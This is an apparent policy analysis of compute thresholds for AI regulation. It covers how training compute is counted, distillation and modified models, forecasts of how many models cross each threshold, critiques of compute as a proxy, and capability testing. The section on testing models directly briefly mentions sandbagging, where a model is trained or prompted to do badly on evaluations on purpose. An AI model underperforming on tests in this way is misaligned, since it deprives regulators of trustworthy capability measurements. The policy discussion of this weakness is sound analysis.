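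The Commission's test for when the short formula is safe to use doesn't work as written. It requires the number of parameters to be well above a twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. For an input of 131,000 tokens, a twelfth is about 11,000, so even tiny language models pass, because they have millions of parameters. The Commission probably meant the model's width, which is the number of values the model holds for each token at each layer, because the 2020 paper it cites for the formula compares width with a twelfth of the input tokens.

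The word "active" matters most for a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. Suppose such a model has a trillion parameters, uses 40 billion of them for each token, and trains on 20 trillion tokens. The correct total is 6 × 40 billion × 20 trillion = 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold. Counting all trillion parameters would give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above even California's threshold.

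### When the two methods disagree

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Earlier research they cite put the largest gap at about a factor of two.

Much of the gap comes from work that the chips do but the formula leaves out. To save memory, for instance, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. If they recalculate everything, each token takes 8 operations per parameter instead of 6. A hardware count is then a third higher, unless the developer's utilisation figure already excludes the repeated work. The Commission leaves recomputation out of the total because it doesn't make the model more capable. Hardware counts can also include crashed jobs and tests that ran on the same chips, and they miss any work done on another company's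 machines.

The Commission lets providers use either method, as long as, in their best judgement, the true total is within 30% of the figure they report. A company that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP could have a true total between 6.3 × 10^24 and 1.17 × 10^25, the upper end of which is above the threshold. The tolerance is too small to cover the largest disagreements between the methods. If one method gives twice the total of the other, no true value lies within 30% of both, so the provider has to find out which is wrong. Providers must also document their assumptions and, when they notify the Commission, give the figure to two significant digits.

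Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both figures and that an average of the two be compared with the threshold. In the main text they use the geometric mean (the square root of the two figures multiplied together), but in the annex they recommend the harmonic mean, which is always a little lower when the figures differ. For most models the choice makes no difference. But if the two methods give 8 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 1.02 × 10^25, above a threshold of 10^25, and the harmonic mean is 9.9 × 10^24, below it. A law that adopts this approach will therefore have to specify which average to use.

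### What belongs in the total

When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99% of the compute that went into a model, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. It therefore hardly mattered whether the other stages were counted. Erben and colleagues estimate that one of Llama 3.1 405B's fine-tuning stages took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1% of its pre-training compute. By 2025 the other stages' share was growing fast. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about a fifth of the compute for its R1 model on the later stages, mainly to improve the model's reasoning.

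The AI Act counts "cumulative" compute, which, according to a recital, covers activities meant to make the model more capable before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission interprets this as all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, with listed exceptions. It uses this broad count only for the 10^25 threshold. For the 10^23 threshold, it counts only compute that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters.

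Erben and colleagues propose an "inclusionary-by-default" rule. A computation counts if it directly updates the parameters of the final model or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. The rule excludes all other computation, so it covers less than its name suggests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are leading AI developers, gives shorter advice in its *Issue Brief*, which has no specific rules for synthetic data or distillation, two of the hardest cases.

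**Reinforcement learning.** In this stage the model attempts many problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the computer adjusts the parameters to make good attempts more likely. The short formula leaves out the forward passes that generate the attempts. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters generates 5 trillion tokens of attempts, and the developer trains it on the best trillion. Generation takes 2 × 100 billion × 5 trillion = 10^24 FLOP and training takes 6 × 100 billion × 1 trillion = 6 × 10^23 FLOP, so the formula alone would give less than 40% of the total.

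AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system from 2017, is a more extreme case. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move in its practice games and only about 10^11 to learn from that move. Erben and colleagues would count both, because the practice games depended on what the system could do at the time. The Commission's general rule would also count both.

The grader is often a separate AI called a reward model. Developers usually train it first and then leave it unchanged, and in that case both the Commission and Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to train it. Epoch AI objects that the quality of the reward model largely determines what the main model learns.

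**Synthetic data.** Developers also train models on text that other models have written. The Commission counts the compute used to generate this text, including any the developer discards, unless the text is publicly accessible. A company that wants a trillion tokens of high-quality text and keeps a tenth of what it generates has to generate 10 trillion. With a model of 400 billion parameters, that takes 2 × 400 billion × 10 trillion = 8 × 10^24 FLOP, or four-fifths of the EU's threshold. Epoch AI estimates that generating the data for Microsoft's phi-4, which relied unusually heavily on synthetic data, took about 25% as much compute as pre-training.

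Erben and colleagues recommend leaving reusable synthetic data out of the count because it keeps its value for training other models and a company that buys it usually can't find out how much compute went into it. They acknowledge that the recital lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count, so their recommendation fits the Act poorly. The Commission's version also has a weakness, since a developer can remove the compute used to generate synthetic data from its total by publishing the data. Publishing has a commercial cost, though, because competitors can then use the data too.

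All three sources exclude failed experiments, on the grounds that people learn from them but the final model contains nothing of them. It is less clear what to exclude when a company trains three complete candidates with 5 × 10^24 FLOP each and releases the best one. The company has used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP but would presumably report 5 × 10^24. The Commission counts rejected text samples because all of them were needed to find the good ones, and that reason seems to apply to rejected candidates too.

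**Merged models.** Developers can combine several models into one by averaging their weights. The Commission counts the compute used to produce all the weights that were combined. Erben and colleagues specify that the compute for a shared base model counts only once. If a developer starts from a base model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, trains three specialised versions with another 10^24 FLOP each and merges them, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Adding up the total compute for each version would give 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP because it would count the base model three times.

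But Erben and colleagues would count only the compute of the largest model when models are combined into a mixture of experts. Ten separately trained models of 9 × 10^24 FLOP each would then count as 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the Commission's rule the total would be 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and the Frontier Model Forum would also add all ten if the developer trained the combined model further. Erben and colleagues concede that their rule could let developers hide compute, and suggest that regulators revisit it if that happens.

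The Frontier Model Forum would not add up models that merely work side by side, such as a chatbot and a separate safety filter. The main differences are as follows:

| Computation | Erben and colleagues | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts generated for reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts under the general rule | No specific rule |
| Reusable synthetic data | Left out | Counts unless public, including rejected samples | No specific rule |
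| Training a teacher or reward model | Usually left out | Left out | No specific rule |
| Abandoned experiments | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Merged models | Shared base once, plus each branch | All weights that went in | All parts, if trained further together |
| Tolerance | Items below 20% of the total need no detailed tracking | 30% error in the estimate | Approximations below 5% |

The 20% allowance in the first column could weaken the threshold. Erben and colleagues don't make clear whether developers may leave the small items out of the total or only out of the itemised report. If the total may exclude these items, a developer could use almost 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP and still report less than 10^25. The regulator could, however, ask the developer to count any particular item.

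### A small model distilled from a large one

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". The student learns the probability the teacher gives every possible next token, rather than only which token came next in a text. This is much more informative, so the student learns faster. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute.

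Suppose a company has a teacher with 400 billion parameters, which it trained on 15 trillion tokens. It then trains a student with 70 billion parameters on the same 15 trillion tokens and runs the teacher over all of them to get its probabilities. The computation has three parts:

- training the student: 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP
- running the teacher for the student: 2 × 400 billion × 15 trillion = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP
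- training the teacher: 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

| What the total includes | FLOP | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Student's training and the teacher's output | 1.8 × 10^25 | Yes |
| All three parts | 5.4 × 10^25 | Yes |

Most of the argument about distillation concerns the teacher's training, but here the compute used to generate the teacher's output is enough to determine whether the student crosses the threshold. Generating that output takes almost twice as much compute as training the student, because the teacher is nearly six times as large.

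The Commission explicitly excludes the compute used to train the teacher. It doesn't mention the compute used to generate the teacher's probabilities, but this probably counts, because the probabilities clearly contribute to the student's capabilities and resemble private synthetic data. Erben and colleagues would also count it. The student is above the threshold whether or not this compute is included.

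If the teacher instead wrote 15 trillion tokens of ordinary text for the student to learn from, the company would use the same amount of compute. The Commission would still count that compute unless the company published the text. But Erben and colleagues would treat the text as reusable data and leave out the compute used to write it, so the student's total would drop to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Their rule gives developers a reason to choose one training method over another, a problem they warn definitions of compute can cause.

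The total compute counted can also depend on who owns the teacher, the model whose output is used as training data. A company that rents access to another firm's model may not know how many parameters that model has, in which case it can only guess how much compute it took to generate the output.

### When someone else modifies the model

In the EU, all later training by the original provider, or on its behalf, adds to the same model's total, so a model can cross the threshold long after its release. If a company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and then updates it every six months with another 6 × 10^23, the fourth update brings the total to 1.04 × 10^25. So providers whose first estimate is below the threshold still have to keep a running total.

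The Commission is more lenient when a different company modifies the model. That company becomes a provider, with a provider's duties, only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold for such a change is a third of the original model's training compute, or about 1.27 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B. To exceed it, the company would have to train all 405 billion parameters on more than 5.2 trillion tokens, which would cost roughly $18 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are this large today.

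The Commission chose a fraction because training on the same amount of text takes more compute on a larger model. Training on a trillion tokens takes 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP for a model with 7 billion parameters and 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP for one with 405 billion. If both models were originally trained on 15 trillion tokens, the extra trillion takes a fifteenth of the original compute in both cases. A fixed number of FLOP would affect only those who modify large models.

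A modifier that doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it uses a fallback threshold. This is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or 3.3 × 10^24, if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP, or 3.3 × 10^22, otherwise. The second threshold can be very strict. If the original model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a modifier that knows this can use up to 3 × 10^24 FLOP without becoming a provider, but one that can't find out or estimate the figure reaches its threshold at 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about a hundredth as much.

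When a modifier crosses the threshold, its documentation, copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the modification. If the original model posed systemic risk, the law presumes that the new one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the duties for models with systemic risk.

The one-third rule leaves a gap just below the threshold. Suppose a company releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another company adds 2.9 × 10^24. The total, 1.19 × 10^25, is over the threshold, but the second company used less than a third of the original compute, so on the Commission's indicative test it is not a provider. The first company isn't responsible for what the second one did. It appears that nobody has to notify the Commission, though the first company would have had to if it had done all the training itself. If three companies modify a model in turn and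 each adds 30% of the original compute, the total almost doubles without any of them reaching one third. The Commission could still treat one of them as a provider if it found a significant change, or designate the model because of its capabilities.

### Wording that closes the gaps

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examine ways to build a more capable model without crossing a threshold. They cover fine-tuning, the reuse of one model to train another, model expansion, and extra computation when a model runs. They wrote about the American order before its revocation and about the AI Act before the Commission issued its guidelines.

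The American order did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend counting it once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They base this on an estimate that fine-tuning measurably improves a model's performance, by about 2%, once it reaches 14.4%. The rule would spare developers from recording every small adjustment, but the official total would jump when fine-tuning passed 15%. For example, suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and a model's pre-training used 9 × 10^25. Fine-tuning of 14% brings the real total to 1.026 × 10^26, but the official total stays at 9 × 10^25. At 16%, all of the fine-tuning counts and the model is officially above the threshold.

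The 15% figure also looks too high now. The fine-tuned models that Pistillo and Villalobos plot date from 2022, before companies trained models to reason at length. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that it believes OpenAI built on GPT-4o. On a test of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%, although the extra training probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. Some of the gain came from o1 reasoning for longer before it answered, but none of the extra training would have counted under the 15% rule.

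Counting all later training by the same developer is simpler. The Commission does this, and the FRONTIER Act would too. It requires the developer to keep a permanent record of compute for every model, a modest burden for a company that already tracks its spending on chips.

Modifications by other companies are harder to cover. A law could make the modifier responsible whenever the original compute and the modification together exceed the threshold. That would close the gap in the one-third rule, but it would also affect very small projects. If the original took 9.99 × 10^24 FLOP, a modifier would exceed the threshold by adding a little over 10^22 FLOP, which costs about $14,000. The rule would therefore need a minimum size for the modification. California's vetoed SB 1047 had such a minimum, although only for models already above the bill's threshold. A fine-tuned version counted as a new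 covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

Model expansion means adding parameters to a trained model and continuing the training, instead of training a larger model from scratch. This can leave a gap in compute thresholds, which the law can partly close by counting the compute used to train any weights the developer started from, as the Commission now does. Developers have records of that compute for their own models but may have to estimate it for someone else's.

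This wording counts the compute that developers actually used. Pistillo and Villalobos also want to adjust for the compute that expansion saves, which they estimate at 20 to 76%. If an expanded model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP in all, an equivalent model trained from scratch would have taken 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP at a 20% saving, or 2.5 × 10^25 at 76%. The EU's threshold lies between these two figures, so the developer and the regulator would have to agree on the saving before they knew whether the model was covered. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments that were not designed to measure such savings.

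They similarly suggest allowing for a compute saving of up to about ten times from distillation and related kinds of reuse. If a regulator applied the full factor to every model trained this way, the 10^25 threshold would become 10^24 for those models. The lower threshold would cover the student in the example above, however its teacher's output was counted, but it would also cover many models that gained much less from their teachers. Counting the teacher's actual output is more precise if the developer itself ran the teacher.

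An early draft of SB 1047 would have dealt with all these techniques at once. It covered any model trained with enough compute that a developer could reasonably expect it to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. A distilled or expanded model could therefore be covered without anyone calculating how much compute the technique had saved. But the developer would have had to predict benchmark scores before training, and a regulator who disagreed would have had no simple figure to check. The final bill instead used a plain count of operations and a cost test.

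## Choosing the number and revising it

The amount of compute that should trigger legal duties depends on which models the law is meant to cover. One aim is to find the few most advanced models, so that officials learn about new abilities when they first appear. Another is to cover every model above a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a pathogen, however many of these models there are. Both aims might lead to the same threshold when a law passes, but they require very different thresholds within a year or two.

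### Two aims that need different numbers

A threshold meant for the most advanced models has to rise, because developers keep using more compute. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. A threshold meant for a fixed ability has to fall, because better methods let developers reach that ability with less compute. Suppose they need a third as much each year, and both thresholds start at 10^26 FLOP:

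| | Most advanced models (× 5 a year) | Fixed ability (÷ 3 a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| After 1 year | 5 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| After 2 years | 2.5 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| After 3 years | 1.25 × 10^28 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

After three years, the two thresholds differ by a factor of about 3,400. On H100s rented at $2 an hour, a run at the higher threshold would cost about $17 billion and a run at the lower one about $5 million.

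Erben and colleagues, in their study for the Joint Research Centre, recommend the first aim, using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models and leaving everything else to other rules. They say a threshold might also rise because a regulator can examine only a limited number of models, and because an ability that is dangerous today may become less so once society has built defences against it.

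### How fast methods improve

The falling threshold is also harder to calculate, because researchers know less about algorithmic progress than about the growth of training runs. In 2024 Epoch AI compared 231 language models and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement a year. The 95% interval is 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. Over three years, a threshold that starts at 10^26 would fall to 1.7 × 10^25 at the slow end and 6.7 × 10^23 at the fast end. The estimate covers only pre-training, not improvements in the later stages.

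Other methods give similar figures. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues took the fall in the price of running open models, removed the part due to cheaper hardware, and got about threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models tested on different benchmarks on a single scale, gives estimates higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. A forum post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, quotes a 2025 guess of about fourfold from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

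One estimate is far outside this range. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI safety, looks only at models that reached some level of ability with less training compute than any model before them. On that measure, the compute needed to reach a given level halves every two months. The 60-fold figure depends on subjective weights for the different levels, and part of the gain may come from distillation, in which developers who are catching up train on the output of more advanced models. But a regulator would also have to care about models made cheaply this way. At 60-fold a year, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to 4.6 × 10^20 in three years to keep covering the same ability. A run of that size costs about $640, and no regulator could keep track of everyone who can afford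 one.

Erben and colleagues also say that measuring efficiency gains at the scale of frontier models is prohibitively expensive, and that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly. They ask whether regulators could fund their own ablation studies, in which researchers train a model with and without one improvement to see how much that improvement contributes.

### How many models each threshold covers

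A regulator that wants to cover only the most advanced models can set the threshold according to how many models it is able to examine, but it needs a forecast of how many will exceed a given threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) provides such a forecast up to 2028.

They began with the world's total AI compute, which they expect to grow 4.1-fold a year. This rate is a weighted average of two figures. Training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models grew 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023, while a forecast based on chip production and data-centre construction gave 3.4-fold. They gave the lower figure three times the weight. They then assigned 40% of each year's compute to training models for release, falling to 30% from 2027, and the rest to research experiments and running models.

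The next step was to divide the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023 about 90% of it went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, and they assumed that this pattern would roughly continue. They let the largest model's share vary between 5% and 50%. A low share means that many developers can train at the top level, so the count goes up. Finally, they drew models at random until they had spent the compute in each size band, and repeated the exercise 1,000 times. These are the median totals at the end of each year, with 90% intervals in brackets:

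| End of | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

Each threshold covers more new models every year than the year before. In the median forecast, 32 models cross 10^25 FLOP in 2026 and 48 in 2028.

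Kumar and Manning tested their method on the years 2020 to 2023, and the true counts all fell inside their 90% intervals. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast, but it is weaker than that because they took the method's main assumptions from the same years. One of those assumptions has held up reasonably well since. For their lower growth figure, they assumed that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year and that the share of it in use for AI would grow 1.5-fold. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Multiplying this by 1.5 gives 3.75, a little below the 4.1 they used.

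Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) makes a separate forecast from investment in the largest training cluster, the price of chips and the length of training runs. It predicts about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's median, and 80 by 2028, near the top of their interval. The forecast for 2030 is 235 models, but it falls to 61 if investment levels off and only a few companies stay near the frontier, and rises to 528 in a boom with many competitors.

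Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 has 33 entries, and Epoch could not rule out 22 more. The newest entries date from mid-2025, so the list doesn't give a current count, but 33 is about halfway between Kumar and Manning's medians for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. Only two of the 33, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26.

Most of these estimates are rough. Epoch AI marks only nine of the 33 as high-precision. For many of the others, it inferred training compute from benchmark scores, a method that is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For instance, Epoch AI estimates 1.6 × 10^25 for Claude 3 Opus. If that is too high by the average factor, the true figure is about 7 × 10^24, below the EU's threshold.

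Both forecasts probably also undercount. They rely on the notable-models database, which includes a model only if it is, for example, widely cited, widely used or expensive to train. Nearly all of the largest models qualify, but many smaller ones don't. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, and its database had compute estimates for only 84 of the notable ones. As frontier models grow, 10^25 FLOP will become an ordinary size and the forecasts will miss more of the models above it. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects that by the end of 2027 one Microsoft site in Wisconsin will be able to complete over 225 GPT-4-sized training runs a month. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the EU's threshold.

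### The advice to move the EU's threshold to 10^26

Erben and colleagues recommend that the EU raise its threshold tenfold, from 10^25 to 10^26. They argue that the current threshold covers too many models, including ones from earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk, and that officials would work on those when they should be studying the most advanced models. Their forecast gives little indication of how many models would exceed 10^25, since its interval across three dates up to August 2026 runs from 25 to 2,007.

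Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would reduce the number of models covered at the end of 2026 from 77 to 24, according to Kumar and Manning's median forecast. The lower threshold already covered about 24 models at the end of 2024, so the change would offset about two years of growth in the number of covered models. By the end of 2028 the higher threshold would cover 81 models, several times the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues want to single out.

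They therefore also recommend reviewing the threshold twice a year. At each review, the regulator would consider how many models the threshold covers, how much more capable recent models have become, and what is known about gains in efficiency. It would also have to allow for growth before the next review, since training compute doubles roughly every six months. If the largest run today is 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the regulator wants to cover models within a factor of ten of the largest, it should expect a run of 10^27 FLOP by the next review and set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP.

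Elsewhere, the study leans towards continuous assessment by a permanent office, which would build up expertise and could react to a sudden breakthrough. Developers would find this harder to plan around. Training runs take two to six months, so a threshold that changed without warning could alter a company's duties during a run. The study suggests publishing a non-binding forecast of the threshold's likely range.

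Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would also exempt some capable models from the duties that apply automatically. Erben and colleagues accept this because the Commission can still designate a model below the threshold, but the Commission would first have to notice the model.

### Fixed, relative and revisable thresholds

A fixed number is the easiest kind of threshold to comply with, since a developer can check its plans against the statute years ahead, but more models cross it over time. A threshold set in dollars would allow more compute each year without being revised. Erben and colleagues cite one estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million and another that the cost of computation falls by a factor of about 1.35 each year. After three years, $7 million would buy about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but the largest runs are growing far faster than that. Cost is also harder to measure than compute.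 The H100 figures used earlier put a 10^25 FLOP run at about $14 million, and a rule would also have to specify whether salaries and failed experiments count.

The number of models covered stays much steadier if the threshold is relative to the largest run so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that 14 to 16 new models a year will be within a factor of ten of the largest from 2025 to 2028, although the 90% intervals run from 6 to 35. A regulator with less capacity could use a factor of about three, which would cover 6 to 8 a year. Kumar and Manning suggest fixing the reference point for a few months at a time. In January, for example, the regulator would look up the largest existing model, and any model begun in the next three months with at least a tenth as much compute would be subject to extra duties.

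A relative threshold gives developers a reason to influence it. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest known run, which used 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A company planning a run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP is covered, because the threshold is 5 × 10^25. If a rival then announces a run of 2 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 2 × 10^26 and the company no longer has the extra duties, whether or not the announcement was accurate. Erben and colleagues warn of this kind of strategic disclosure.

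Outsiders may also be unable to tell from public information which training run is the largest. In July 2026, a year after Grok 4's release, Epoch AI still listed its training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Larger runs may have happened since, but many developers no longer publish the details that outsiders need to estimate them. A regulator would have to rely on confidential declarations, and smaller companies would not know the threshold until the regulator published it.

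The third option is a number in the law that an agency may change. The EU has this arrangement, but 14 months after MLex reported plans for an update, the Commission had not changed the number. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the largest runs grew about 6.5-fold in that time. The FRONTIER Act allows the number to be raised but not lowered. That suits a law aimed at the most advanced models, but a law aimed at models with a fixed level of ability needs a threshold that falls over time.

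An agency that can revise the threshold becomes a target for lobbying, and developers can time their runs around a scheduled review. Erben and colleagues suggest two safeguards, a minimum period between changes and an emergency procedure for truly unexpected developments.

### The case against compute as a proxy

Some critics think the choice of number matters less than the choice to measure compute. Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argued that the link between compute and ability was becoming unpredictable and that neither 10^25 nor 10^26 had a clear scientific justification. Erben and colleagues answer the second objection by deriving the number from how many models a regulator wants to examine. This makes the number less arbitrary, but it then reflects the regulator's capacity and has no direct connection to danger.

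Hooker's main evidence was that small models often outperform larger ones. Van der Geest (2025) repeated the argument in *Bigger Might Not Be Better* after DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as leading American models with much less compute. Defenders of thresholds reply that a frontier threshold only has to cover a new ability when it first appears. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a late 2024 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, pointed out that the leading language models had consistently been those with the most training compute. Companies have also tended to use efficiency gains to build better models rather than cheaper ones.

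The reply works if the regulator can act on what it learns from the first dangerous model before others catch up. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, an ability that first appears at 10^26 FLOP will need only 10^25 FLOP after about two years. If it falls 60-fold a year, this takes less than seven months.

The growing role of post-training, the later stages in which a developer refines a trained model, is a more serious problem. Erben and colleagues wrote that compute thresholds would stop working if developers kept reusing the same base models and improved them with post-training that takes little compute, but they saw no sign of this. Soon afterwards OpenAI released GPT-5, which was probably the first GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), because OpenAI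 focused on scaling up post-training on a smaller model.

According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each earlier GPT generation was about a hundred times larger than the one before, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training. The article quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI was disappointed that GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

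Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5's training compute as 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a low-precision estimate. If that is right, GPT-5 took less than this and was below the 10^26 threshold that California, New York and South Korea have chosen, though probably above the EU's. In its 2024 article, Transformer had suggested, as an example, a threshold above GPT-4's compute and below the amount expected for GPT-5. A regulator that followed the trend and chose 10^26 to cover GPT-5 might therefore have missed it.

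Counting post-training compute in full, as the EU does, only partly solves this. Post-training can add more ability per operation than pre-training, so two models with the same total may differ widely in ability. A training total also doesn't reflect ability gained from letting a model compute for longer when it runs. One response is to apply duties to large developers as companies, whatever the size of each model. Another is to wait, since Epoch AI's article argued that GPT-6 would probably return to the old pattern. But Epoch AI made that forecast about a year before GPT-6 came out, and a law needs to work for the exceptions as well.

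Compute is also a poor predictor of specific dangers. It predicts average scores across many tests, but Erben and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't reliably predict performance on any single task. An official who knows that a model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train can infer that it is probably good at many things, but very little about whether it can help someone break into a power grid.

van der Geest goes further and argues that harm depends mostly on how people use a system. She gives the example of the Dutch tax agency, whose simple risk-scoring algorithm wrongly marked families as likely benefit fraudsters, many of them from minorities. Some lost their children or went deeply into debt. The algorithm needed almost no computing power. Transformer's article concedes that compute thresholds are badly suited to problems such as racial bias, and defends them only for dangers that no model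 poses yet but a future one might. The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses, which apply regardless of training compute.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Van der Geest would keep compute as one measure among several, combine it with capability tests and studies of real-world impact, and compare each new model with the best existing ones. They still disagree about whether legislators who have a convenient number will neglect the harms it doesn't measure.

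### Testing models directly

Since compute is only a proxy for ability, a regulator could measure ability directly. The law would name a set of tests, and developers would have extra duties for any model that scored above a certain level. One test is too narrow for this, so Erben and colleagues suggest combining the results of many into a single score. A scale like the one in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* could rank models together even if they had been tested on different benchmarks.

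A threshold based on test scores wouldn't need adjusting for better training methods, but test scores are easier to manipulate than compute totals. A developer can train or prompt a model to do badly on purpose (sandbagging), or submit a different version from the one it sells. Even when the developer isn't cheating, a low score is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, because it may fail a task under one prompt and manage it under another. The results also come too late to show whether the weights need protecting during training.

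Then there is the cost. Erben and colleagues call benchmarks "somewhat resource intensive", while Transformer's article predicts that compulsory testing of every new model would ruin many start-ups. They are talking about different things. Running a public benchmark is mostly automatic, whereas finding out whether a model can help with a biological attack takes specialists. Neither source gives a price, so suppose that a thorough evaluation takes five specialists four weeks, or 20 person-weeks, and that each of them works 46 weeks a year. The staff needed would be:

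- about 7 people for 15 new models a year, roughly the number within a factor of ten of the largest run
- about 15 people for the 34 models that Kumar and Manning's medians add above 10^26 in 2028
- about 21 people for the 48 that they add above 10^25 in the same year
- about 140 people, for a full year, to test once each of the 324 models above 10^23 that Epoch AI knew of in May 2025

On these assumptions, a regulator could afford to test every new model above 10^25. Testing everything above 10^23 would be far more expensive, and most of the work would go into models that are very unlikely to be dangerous.

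For this reason Transformer's article, like Heim and Koessler, proposes using compute as a first filter and basing any restrictions on test results. If a whole generation of models turned out to be harmless, the regulator would raise the threshold. Under this system, it makes sense to set the threshold as low as the testing staff can handle, because missing a dangerous model could be far worse than spending some staff time on a harmless one. The regulator could also run cheap public benchmarks on models below the threshold and fully evaluate any that score like much larger ones. In the EU, the Commission could then use its power to designate such a model for the upper tier.

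## Limiting how much a model is run

A training threshold does not limit how much anyone uses a model after training. The two main reasons to want such a limit are that a model often gives better answers if it computes for longer, and that a company running many instances at once has something like a very large staff.

Running models already takes much of the industry's computation. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, cite Google's report that inference took 60% of its machine-learning energy between 2019 and 2021, and Meta's figure of 65% for its language model in 2022. They also correct a common misreading of a study of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, as evidence that training dominates. Training BLOOM caused 50.5 tonnes of emissions and each answer caused at least 368 milligrams, so about 137 million answers would cause as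 much as training did. A service that handles a billion queries a day would reach that number in a little over three hours.

### More computation per answer

A model can use extra computation in sequence, by reasoning for longer before it answers, or in parallel, by making many attempts and choosing one. Suppose a model solves a certain problem 5% of the time and its attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, and with 100 attempts it is over 99%. More attempts don't help if the model can't solve the problem at all. Someone also has to recognise the right answer, which is easy when the answer is a program that can be tested and much harder when it is a business plan.

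The effect appeared in game-playing systems before language models. AlphaGo Zero was far stronger when it searched ahead than when it played the first move its network suggested. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues model a language model's reasoning as a partly random walk through a network of skills. From this they derive that accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of the compute used, as experiments had already found. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 percentage points, going from 50% to 80% takes a thousand times as much. At that rate, if a rule cut a company's computation to a tenth, the company could keep the same number of instances and lose 10 points of accuracy, or keep its accuracy and run a tenth as many instances. A limit on running therefore restricts the amount of work much more than its quality.

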